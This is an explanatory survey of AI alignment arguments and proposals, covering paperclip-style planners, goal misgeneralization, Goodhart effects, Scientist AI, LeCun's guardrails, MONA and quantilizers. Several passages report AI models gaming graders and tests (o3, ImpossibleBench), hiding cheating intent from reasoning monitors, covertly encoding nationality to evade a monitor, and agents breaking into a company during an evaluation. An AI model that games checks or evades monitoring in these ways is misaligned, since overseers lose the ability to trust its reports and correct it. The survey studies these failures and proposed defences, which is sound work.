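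In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed or ordered far too many paperclips. One copy of the model might also have noticed that the copies were working at cross purposes and written code to coordinate them. Later copies could have improved that code until the programs around the model formed a powerful agent that worked only to get paperclips. The model wouldn't need to want paperclips, because the user's question supplied the ranking.

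One commenter said the essay read "more like a story than an argument" and objected to separating planning from execution, because an agent has to keep thinking while it acts. Another pointed out that extreme optimisation often produces something harmless, such as a measurement of a piece of wood to the nearest atom. Veedrac answered that such results are safe because the task leaves so little room for anything else. A request for a program that would get the measurement taken leaves much more room.

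The escalation in the story is speculative, since it depends on a long series of programs working in circumstances the model can't see. The beginning is more convincing, because a request for "lots of paperclips by tomorrow" leaves out nearly everything else the user cares about, and a system can carry out that request without having a goal of its own. The user's decision to read the code first is a weaker safeguard than it was in 2022, because developers now let many agents run the code they write.

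Ngo suggested that a planner might be safer if it could output only a short outline for people to follow. Yudkowsky replied that the danger depends on how hard the plan is to find. A program that prints "go save the world" is harmless but useless. To produce an outline that people couldn't have thought of, the planner would have to predict the responses of many complicated parts of the world, and the people following the outline might not foresee its consequences.

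### A successful plan drawn at random

Rob Bensinger argues in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that most plans for an ambitious goal are lethal, which would make it more dangerous that people can't check them. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written in some formal language, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. We know only that the plan would succeed at something far beyond present human ability, such as creating a fast computer simulation of a human brain. He claims that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

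He gives three reasons. A plan that achieves something so difficult usually involves gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. It is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats. Finally, people are made of usable material, depend on resources the plan could use, and might build a rival system. The plan can be dangerous even if no mind involved hates people, and once it exists, the danger doesn't require a mind at all.

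A small example shows how success alone can select for damage. Suppose a disk has 100 folders of equal size, and five of them hold things the user can't replace. The user needs to delete 50 folders to free enough space. If we draw one of these plans at random, the chance that it spares all five is

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.03

About 97% of the plans that free the space therefore destroy something irreplaceable, although none of them involves seeking power or treating the user as a threat. A commenter on Veedrac's essay made a similar point about human life, which depends on conditions such as oxygen and sunlight levels staying within narrow limits. A plan that changes the world drastically for some other purpose is likely to push at least one of these conditions outside its limits.

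This supports Bensinger's claim, but doesn't prove it. In the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, one reader asked why lethal plans should dominate if the only condition is that the plan succeeds. The question is fair because longer plans are less likely to be drawn. If each extra binary digit halves a plan's chance, and the steps for seizing resources take 20 digits to write, adding those steps makes a plan about a million times less likely. Lethal plans could still dominate if there were enough of them, or if avoiding harm took even more digits to write. Bensinger doesn't estimate the number of lethal plans or the digits needed to avoid harm.

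Bensinger thinks current AI methods are on course to produce something closer to a randomly drawn plan than to the plan of a civilisation of brilliant people. Human plans look safe partly because people share many values and ways of thinking, which depend on complicated machinery in the brain. He doubts that training an AI on human writing would reproduce this machinery, since a system can model people without being like them, just as a weather model can simulate a cloud without being like one.

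The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied that training doesn't pick at random from all the networks that would perform well. Another reader answered that it might still be a random draw, but one weighted towards some kinds of network. Pope pointed out that this describes any method of producing plans, so what matters is how the draw is weighted. To reach Bensinger's conclusion, one would have to show how the weighting in AI training differs from that in human learning. Pope also thought that training on human data gives networks some human-like tendencies.

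A later comment offered a weaker version of the argument. Artificial networks lack many features of human biology and culture, so their plans will probably differ from human plans more than human plans differ from each other. This version is easier to accept, but it no longer implies that the plans would be lethal. Another commenter added that most people aren't reliably ambitious or eager for power, which is at least slight evidence against expecting every intelligent system to be.

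In the disk example, someone who deletes old downloads first will rarely lose a photograph. A program that has learned from many such people might rarely lose one either, even if nobody specified that photographs matter. But if the program learned only from whether enough space was free at the end, nothing in its training favored keeping them. The random-plan argument is therefore a good reason not to select plans for success alone, but it doesn't establish how likely a system with a different training history is to choose a lethal plan.

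### A goal left implicit in training

Training can also rank behaviour without putting a goal into the system it produces, as with the maze rat's stored scores. Yudkowsky gave a similar description of a cat's hunting. Each failure to catch a mouse slightly changes many parts of the cat's brain, until its reactions work together to catch mice. An observer who inspected these reactions one at a time might not find any that searches for a way to catch a mouse.

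Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished such systems from those that do their own searching in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. The minimax program for noughts and crosses is an optimizer, but the program that looks up its moves in a table is not, even though both are designed to win.

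Training is an optimizer because it searches for networks that score well. The network it finds may also be an optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer, as the Sokoban network seems to be. A mesa-optimizer has its own objective, and training tests only whether that objective leads to good scores in the training situations. A different objective that led to the same behaviour in those situations would have scored just as well.

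*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows the effect in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character gets a reward for reaching a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained networks for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the character still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

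Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct, since it was always given for reaching the coin. But in every training level, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward, so training could not favour one goal over the other.

Placing the coin at random in about 2% of the training levels made the mistake much rarer, even though a network that always headed for the end would still have lost little reward. If it missed half of the randomly placed coins, it would have lost only 1% of the possible reward.

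The network may not have had a goal. It could have learned reactions that usually moved the character to the right, without representing the end of the level. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked for a goal representation in a related network, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly redirect the network to places they chose by changing the numbers in these channels. This maze network therefore had a goal representation, though not a single, simple one, since its route also depended on how close the cheese was to the corner.

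In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues found the same kind of error in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner, even though it kept losing points.

To fix this with more varied training, someone has to know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues, explores how to automatically find the cases that reveal a wrong goal. Ordinary training aims for a high average reward, so it does little to correct a mistake that matters in only one level in a thousand. The paper instead proposes finding the levels where the network falls furthest short of the best achievable result, and training on those. The researchers prove that a network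 can pursue the wrong goal and still come close to the best average reward, but not if its worst shortfall is close to the smallest possible. In experiments with small grid worlds, methods based on this idea were better than ordinary training at preventing the problem, though they did not always prevent it.

In all of these experiments the consequences were trivial, and the researchers knew which two goals the training had left mixed up. A developer who trains an assistant on millions of varied tasks can't list everything that happened to go together in them. But varied tasks separate many goals that a single game would leave mixed up, so we can't infer from CoinRun how often a modern assistant will have learned the wrong one.

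### Why reward need not become the goal

People often describe these systems as trying to get reward. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a common form of reinforcement learning, each action changes the network's adjustable numbers in proportion to

R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make that action more likely. A large reward R causes a large change, and a negative reward reverses the direction. The reward changes the network, but the formula doesn't require the network to predict the reward or have it as a goal.

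Turner describes a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever was going on inside the robot at the time, which was probably about rubbish and bins. Suppose the robot later works out that the button exists and considers pressing it. Pressing it would strengthen the robot's tendency to press it, but the robot has no reason to want that, because it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button.

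CoinRun fits this account, since the networks went to the end of the level even when the reward was elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, offers some support from language models. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. When the researchers told the models during training that this cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The models therefore learned different things from being rewarded for the same conduct.

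Turner's argument has limits. MuZero predicts rewards and picks the moves that lead to the most reward, so reward is part of such a planner's goal by design. A network may also come to aim at its reward if it can work out how its score is calculated and training rewards it for using that knowledge. Turner shows that this isn't inevitable, but not how often it happens.

### A proxy in place of the goal

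In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but "Goodhart's law" now usually refers to the more general idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A hospital that has to shorten its waiting list can do so by treating more patients or by making the list harder to join.

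Search makes this worse, because a stronger search finds more ways to raise the score. Suppose a system writes programs and picks the one with the highest test score. Of the programs it can think of, 999 in 1,000 are honest attempts with a quality somewhere between 0 and 90, every value being equally likely, and the tests measure that quality exactly. The remaining one in 1,000 rigs the tests, scores 100 and is worthless. If the system considers n programs, the average quality of the winner is

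0.999ⁿ × 90 × n / (n + 1)

The first factor is the chance that none of the n programs rigs the tests, and the rest is the average quality of the best program that doesn't rig them.

| Programs considered | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner rigs the tests | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Average score of the winner | 45 | 82 | 90 | 96 | 100 |
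| Average quality of the winner | 45 | 81 | 81 | 33 | Almost 0 |

Searching more programs raises both the score and the average quality up to about 30 programs, where quality peaks at just under 85. Beyond that, the score keeps rising while the quality falls, slowly at first and then steeply. This differs from the optimizer's curse, which comes from errors in prediction. Here the system predicts every score correctly, so a better world model would not help.

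Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large model play the part of human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. Then they used a smaller model to pick the best of many answers, and checked what the large model thought of the winners. Its rating followed the formula

d × (α − β × d)

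where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the system would normally write, and α and β are constants that depend on the smaller model. The rating rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls. A larger imitator allowed more selection before the decline.

Human approval is a proxy too, because a plan can win approval without being good. Yudkowsky said that even if developers avoided this problem, the planner would still be choosing paths to particular outcomes. Ngo asked whether a system could spend 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system designing microscopic machines spent 1% of its effort working out how to kill its operators, that would be fatal.

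METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 gamed its score in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of research tasks. In one run, o3 was supposed to make a program faster, but it found the answer the grader had already calculated and returned that instead. METR caught o3 gaming its score in only 8 of 1,087 runs on another set of tasks. One likely reason is that the model could see how the scoring worked in the research tasks. When METR described such behaviour to o3 and asked whether it matched what the user wanted, the model answered no all ten times.

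*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures how often AI models game tests. The researchers altered the tests for programming problems to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring the instructions, for example by writing code that recognises the test. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version of the tasks.

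These figures don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary use. ImpossibleBench deliberately gives models contradictory requirements, and a model might reasonably suppose that the tests show what the user really wants. The wording of the instructions made a large difference to how often models cheated, which suggests that some of the cheating came from confusion about the task. Confusion is a less convincing explanation for o3, which could say that the user wouldn't approve of the cheating.

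Gaming also makes it harder to measure what a model can do, because an evaluator could count a gamed run as either a success or a failure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR did not consider its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust. In August 2026, METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

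Turner's argument allows for that finding, but it is hard to explain if he is taken to mean that models won't care about their scores, because the agents were trying to learn about the thing that ranked them. The proxy also diverged from the goal well outside the test, since no one who set the evaluation wanted an attack on a real company.

### How much the abstraction predicts

All four cases rely on the idea that a sufficiently strong search will find whatever its ranking favours. In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about how much we can learn about real systems from this idea. Ngo compared it with Yudkowsky's earlier writing about self-improving machines, which had concentrated on one powerful abstraction. AI then progressed rapidly by a different route, through larger networks and more computing power.

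Yudkowsky replied that his argument about self-improvement hadn't been wrong, but that something more boring had happened first. Ngo answered that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if it assumes that nothing else will get in the way. The argument that capable planning will lead to disaster depends on the same assumption, so another surprise in how AI develops would weaken it, even if nobody could predict that surprise.

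Ngo also asked what the theory had successfully predicted. He argued that a deep theory of intelligent behaviour should help explain things people can check today, and that a close fit with known facts can mislead because people are good at finding theories to suit them. Yudkowsky answered that the theory makes predictions so ordinary that nobody gives it credit for them, such as that people want some things more than others and do what they expect will get them what they want. He admitted that these were not advance predictions. He said we have only two major examples of general intelligence, natural selection and human beings, and have to reason from them as well as we can.

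One of his examples does apply to AI. He said that if someone wants money and a new regulation blocks their way of making it, they will look for a way round the regulation. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested something similar in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to.

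This supports the general idea only modestly, because an economist or a schoolteacher could have predicted it too. It also doesn't settle Ngo's question of whether systems only somewhat more capable than people would search widely enough to try to take over the world. He thought they might understand science far better than we do and still lack long-term aims, because their training would never have required any. Yudkowsky didn't rule this out, and said that a system that only proved mathematical theorems might well be safe. But he expected the methods developers would actually use to produce more general planners first.

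Yudkowsky said he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. This mistake is a reason to doubt his timelines, but a much weaker reason to doubt his account of what planners do.

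## Proposals for governing the ends of a planner

If skill at planning doesn't make the ends good, developers have to secure good ends some other way. Researchers have proposed changes to almost every part of a planner. Some would leave out the evaluator or write a better one. Others would check each plan before it runs, adjust training rewards to change how far ahead the system looks, or weaken the search.

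### Predictors without goals

The most drastic change is to build only the world model. People would ask it questions and decide for themselves what to do with the answers, as they do with a weather forecast.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general system of this kind called Scientist AI. It would form theories to explain its data, use them to answer questions, and report its uncertainty. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check the actions that other AI systems propose. Bengio has founded a nonprofit called LawZero to develop it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to affect the world, and proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two.

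Language models learn to predict what people write, so they may also pick up the goals people express. Scientist AI's training data would instead separate what someone said from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record that the company said so, and the system would have to estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

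The system would also never learn from the effects of its own predictions. A forecaster rewarded for correctly predicting bank failures could learn to predict failures that come true because customers read the forecast and withdraw their money. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rule this out by training on a fixed set of records, so nothing a forecast causes can change its score.

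A forecast can still affect events after training. The 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if Scientist AI didn't exist or had no influence. This removes self-fulfilling predictions, but the answer may be less useful because it leaves out the forecast's own effect. For example, if every driver reads that the bridge would be clear without the forecast, the bridge will fill up.

People will also ask such a system for plans. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio accepts that people want agents and explains how to build one from a predictor. A program can use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. This brings back the evaluator, but in readable code, which is an improvement on a goal hidden in a network, although someone still has to write both goals correctly.

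*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that most plans likely to cure cancer would involve acquiring resources, so even an honest predictor could name a dangerous plan.

The 2026 design therefore has a guardrail, which withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far above what they would be if the system said nothing. It compares the logarithms of the odds, so it measures the ratio between them. A rise from 1% to 2% scores almost the same as a rise from one in a million to two in a million, although the first adds 10,000 times as much risk. The threshold therefore has to suit the harm, and the guardrail can't withhold an answer because of a harm that nobody has specified.

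It is less clear whether a system can predict this well without goal-directed thinking. To forecast a chess game between strong players, a predictor has to work out good moves. Scientist AI would also include a component that proposes intermediate arguments, such as the outline of a proof, and finding useful arguments requires some kind of search.

Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting what an agent will do differs from choosing an answer in order to influence what happens. A chess forecaster, for example, can work out White's best move without favouring White. This answers the conceptual objection, but training might still produce a network that predicts well and also has some other aim.

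Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would make a specified harm too likely even with the guardrail in place. They argue that such a predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. Few networks would do this, and training does not directly reward it.

The theorem depends on how rare dangerous predictors are among networks that fit the training objective equally well. Their rarity among all possible networks isn't enough, because accurate predictors are also rare there and training still produces them. Suppose a harm requires wrong answers to 20 questions, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 occur is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, but if a single flaw causes all of them, the chance is 10%. The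 argument is convincing only if such shared flaws are rare too.

The theorem doesn't cover misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Its guarantee is relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so it doesn't protect against dangers the data don't reveal.

The case for Scientist AI is still mainly theoretical. The 2026 paper lists requirements for separating claims from facts but gives no complete algorithm for doing it. Bengio told Wiblin that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while building a model on the scale of those from the leading companies would cost billions.

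### A fixed cost with guardrails

LeCun, who thinks that agents built on language models act without foresight, wants to replace them with planners that have an explicit evaluator. A world model predicts the states that a sequence of actions would lead to, and the system searches for the sequence with the lowest value of

task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of the states along the way

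In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) calls the guardrails "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". For a robot clearing a table, the task cost might count the dishes still on it, while a guardrail cost might rise whenever the robot moves a knife quickly near a person.

LeCun's 2022 paper on this architecture describes a fixed intrinsic cost that works like an animal's innate drives. It might include pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure at seeing people happy. A separate critic learns to predict future values of this cost. LeCun says neither learning nor outside interference should be able to change the intrinsic cost, because the system might otherwise drift towards bad behaviour. Keeping the cost fixed would protect it from corruption, but would also preserve any flaws in its original design.

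Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that LeCun doesn't explain how to write a good intrinsic cost, the hardwired function that sets the system's basic drives. Some of the drives LeCun suggests could make a system harder to control. A robot that wants to avoid hunger, measured by its battery, has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it from recharging. Leaving out hunger, pain and curiosity wouldn't be enough, because a goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives a system reasons to gain power. The system may also need curiosity to learn.

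The kinder drives are also hard to specify. Byrnes guesses that a developer might pay people to watch video from the robot and rate each frame for whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. The developer would train a neural network to imitate these ratings, then freeze it and use it as part of the cost function. But the network could rate a scene as nearly perfect if it showed people strapped to beds on heroin drips, constantly praising the robot.

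As with errors in a world model, the planner's search will favour any situation that the fixed network or the critic overrates. In a milder example, the robot finds that films of happy people get a high score from the network, and learns to add strange textures that raise the score further.

Byrnes compares LeCun's paper to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that gives only a few sentences to whether the species will care about people. He thinks researchers should settle that question before they do anything else. One could reply that the paper is an early vision that leaves every other part vague too, and that human brains show kind motives are possible. Byrnes agrees that they are possible.

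*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to the architecture that might answer Byrnes's criticisms. Byrnes offers his own plan for similar systems in *Plan for mediocre alignment*, but says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

LeCun expects people to keep choosing the tasks. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he compares future AI systems to research assistants and says that "we will still be their boss". But a boss relies on assistants to understand much that the instructions leave out, and in LeCun's design the guardrails would have to supply what is missing. The robots in LeCun's 2026 slides plan by reducing the distance to a target state, so the demonstrations are evidence that the planning works but provide little evidence about the guardrails.

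### Checking a plan before it runs

A separate check can reject a harmful plan even if the evaluator ranks it highest. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of systems with quantitative safety guarantees. A world model predicts the system's effects, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

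Suppose a delivery van travelling at 12 metres per second has to stop before a crossing 15 metres ahead. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its deceleration under braking. If a is between 6 and 8 metres per second squared in the world model, the van will stop within 9 to 12 metres. The verifier can therefore approve the plan for every braking strength in that range, whereas a simulation would test only some of them.

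The proof is reliable only if the model is accurate. If rain lowers a to 4, the van needs 18 metres to stop and ends up 3 metres into the crossing, even though the verifier worked correctly. The specification may also leave something out, such as whether the car behind has room to stop.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the first problem by allowing the model to be pessimistic. The model should cover every effect that matters to the specification, though not the whole world, and where possible it should overestimate the range of what could happen. Overestimating makes the guarantee more reliable but the system less useful. If the model always allows for ice, with *a* as low as 1, the verifier will reject any approach to the crossing faster than about 5.5 metres per second.

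It is also much easier to specify "stop before the crossing" than "don't harm anyone". The specification only has to rule out unacceptable plans, whereas LeCun's intrinsic cost also has to rank the acceptable ones. But a strong planner may still find a harmful plan that the specification doesn't rule out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a framework, and a proof about a van's brakes is much simpler than a proof about a general-purpose agent would be.

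Developers could use a predictor like Scientist AI where they cannot obtain a proof. If an agent proposed installing a software update, for example, the predictor would estimate the risks before the agent went ahead. *AI Safety* recommends combining such a predictor with other safeguards.

### Approving one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from a whole task, so it can teach a system to prepare a trick now that pays off several steps later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, present a training method that removes this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It scores each action by

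immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is a judgement, by a person or another model, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. It must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent may still understand the long-term effects of its actions, whereas an agent with only immediate goals needn't have a world model.

One experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gained 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every move. The game was supposed to end after one box, but it ended only when the camera detected a box going in, so the agent could score twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera. If the intended route takes 5 moves and the trick takes 12, the intended route earns 0.95 and the trick earns 1.88, so ordinary training favours the trick. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera loses the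 agent 0.01 and earns no approval unless the overseer thinks it will help, so the overseer doesn't have to recognise it as cheating.

MONA agents pushed in one box, while agents rewarded for looking further ahead learned to block the camera. The approval in this experiment came from the calculated values of a well-behaved policy, which is probably better guidance than a person could give. With less accurate approval, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range in which they succeeded without cheating.

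The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests, which made poor code look good. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, thorough ones.

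In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten version. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but cast doubt on the same figures when the applicant was English. It scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and the monitor almost never penalised it. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

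A further test shows why approval must not depend on results. The researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and used the copy's result as the approval for the rewritten application. The model being trained learned to use tone to influence the copy, and the discrimination returned.

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance when people can't understand the best strategy. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so it would have been hard to teach with MONA. MONA can still produce systems that do better than their overseers, because recognising a good plan is often easier than thinking of one. Whether the loss in performance is worth accepting depends on how much people trust the final reward. In Go that reward is exactly right,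 so MONA offers little benefit.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A model could write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or it could mislead the overseer about why an action is useful. The steps must therefore be short enough for the overseer to judge, and nobody knows how short that is for a system far more capable than people. MONA also doesn't remove aims the model already has from other training. The evidence comes from two language-model tasks of two steps each and a toy grid, so it is unclear how much performance an agent that works for days would lose under MONA.

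### Choosing from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed weakening a planner's search for the best action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the problem with a system that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. Taylor's quantilizer takes the actions someone might ordinarily take, ranks them with its evaluator, and picks at random from the best fraction q, instead of looking for the most profitable action of all.

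This limits the harm it can do. Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the ordinary distribution, and let h(a) be the harm it causes, which is zero or more. The actions in the best fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1, and gives every other action a probability of zero. No action's new probability, Q(a), can be more than p(a)/q. The expected harm is therefore

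Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) × h(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm of an ordinary action. If one ordinary action in a million causes a crash and q is 1%, the quantilizer causes a crash at most once in 10,000 choices on average. A system that maximises profit has no such limit and might cause a crash every time. The bound holds even if the evaluator ignores harm, so nobody has to define harm to use it.

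The test-rigging example shows the benefit. As before, one program in 1,000 rigs the tests and scores 100 but is worthless, and the quality of the others is spread evenly from 0 to 90.

| Best fraction q | Chance of picking a rigged program | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 45 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 67 |
| 10% | 1% | 85 |
| 5% | 2% | 86 |
| 1% | 10% | 81 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

A moderate q gets most of the benefit of selection at little risk, but the developer has to choose q without knowing how common rigged programs are.

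The guarantee weakens when a system makes many choices. If it picks separately from the best 10% at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be without this selection. Picking once from a distribution of whole plans avoids this, but the system then can't adjust to what happens unless the plans allow for it. Risk also accumulates with repeated use, so a one in 10,000 risk of a crash leads to about 100 crashes in a million uses.

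A quantilizer is also poorly suited to tasks that ordinary actions almost never achieve. If one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, q has to be around one in a billion to make that plan likely, and the bound then allows a billion times the ordinary harm. Taylor's title fairly describes the method as a safer alternative "for limited optimization". The bound is proved mathematically and doesn't depend on experiments, but a developer still needs a distribution of ordinary actions that is useful and almost always harmless.

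### Agents that seek good marks for their plans

LeCun's planner searches for plans that minimize its cost function, and MONA trains an agent on an overseer's approval. Alex Turner has argued that reward need not become a system's goal, and he objects to training an agent to seek the highest evaluation of its plans.

Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, so they train it to propose plans that an expert thinks will produce many. If this training works perfectly, the agent's goal will be a high estimate from the expert. An honest plan might produce 1,000 diamonds and be estimated at 1,000, while a plan with a misleading description might produce none but be estimated at a million. The agent will prefer the misleading plan. Making the expert harder to fool helps, but the agent will still look for the expert's mistakes.

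Turner would rather train an agent to value diamonds directly. Such an agent also has to judge its plans, but it has no reason to fool itself. If it notices that a plan looks good only because of an error in its estimate, it will reject the plan, because the plan won't produce diamonds. In the same way, a parent who wants a child to be healthy doesn't look for a thermometer that always shows a normal temperature. Turner concludes that an agent's values don't have to withstand a search for their weaknesses, because the agent is searching for plans that serve those values.

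One objection to Turner's argument is that developers might instil slightly wrong values. An agent that learned to value anything that sparkles like a diamond could competently fill warehouses with glass, and it wouldn't regard this as a mistake. On this view, both approaches can fail, and Turner has to show that wrong values are less likely or less harmful than an evaluator that the agent can fool. He shows that the two failures are different but doesn't compare their risks.

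Some of Turner's defenders point out that a realistic agent considers only a few plans, so it is unlikely to come across one that exploits a flaw. Critics answer that those few plans are not a random sample, so their safety depends on what produced them. Turner thinks an agent's values also shape which plans it considers. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman will think of different plans, as well as judging the same plans differently.

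Another reply is that developers can't always avoid searching against a learned evaluation. When a new task is too slow or dangerous to learn by trial and error, the system has to use its learned evaluation to compare predicted results. Turner's agent would do this too, so his proposal depends on the agent recognising when its own evaluation is wrong.
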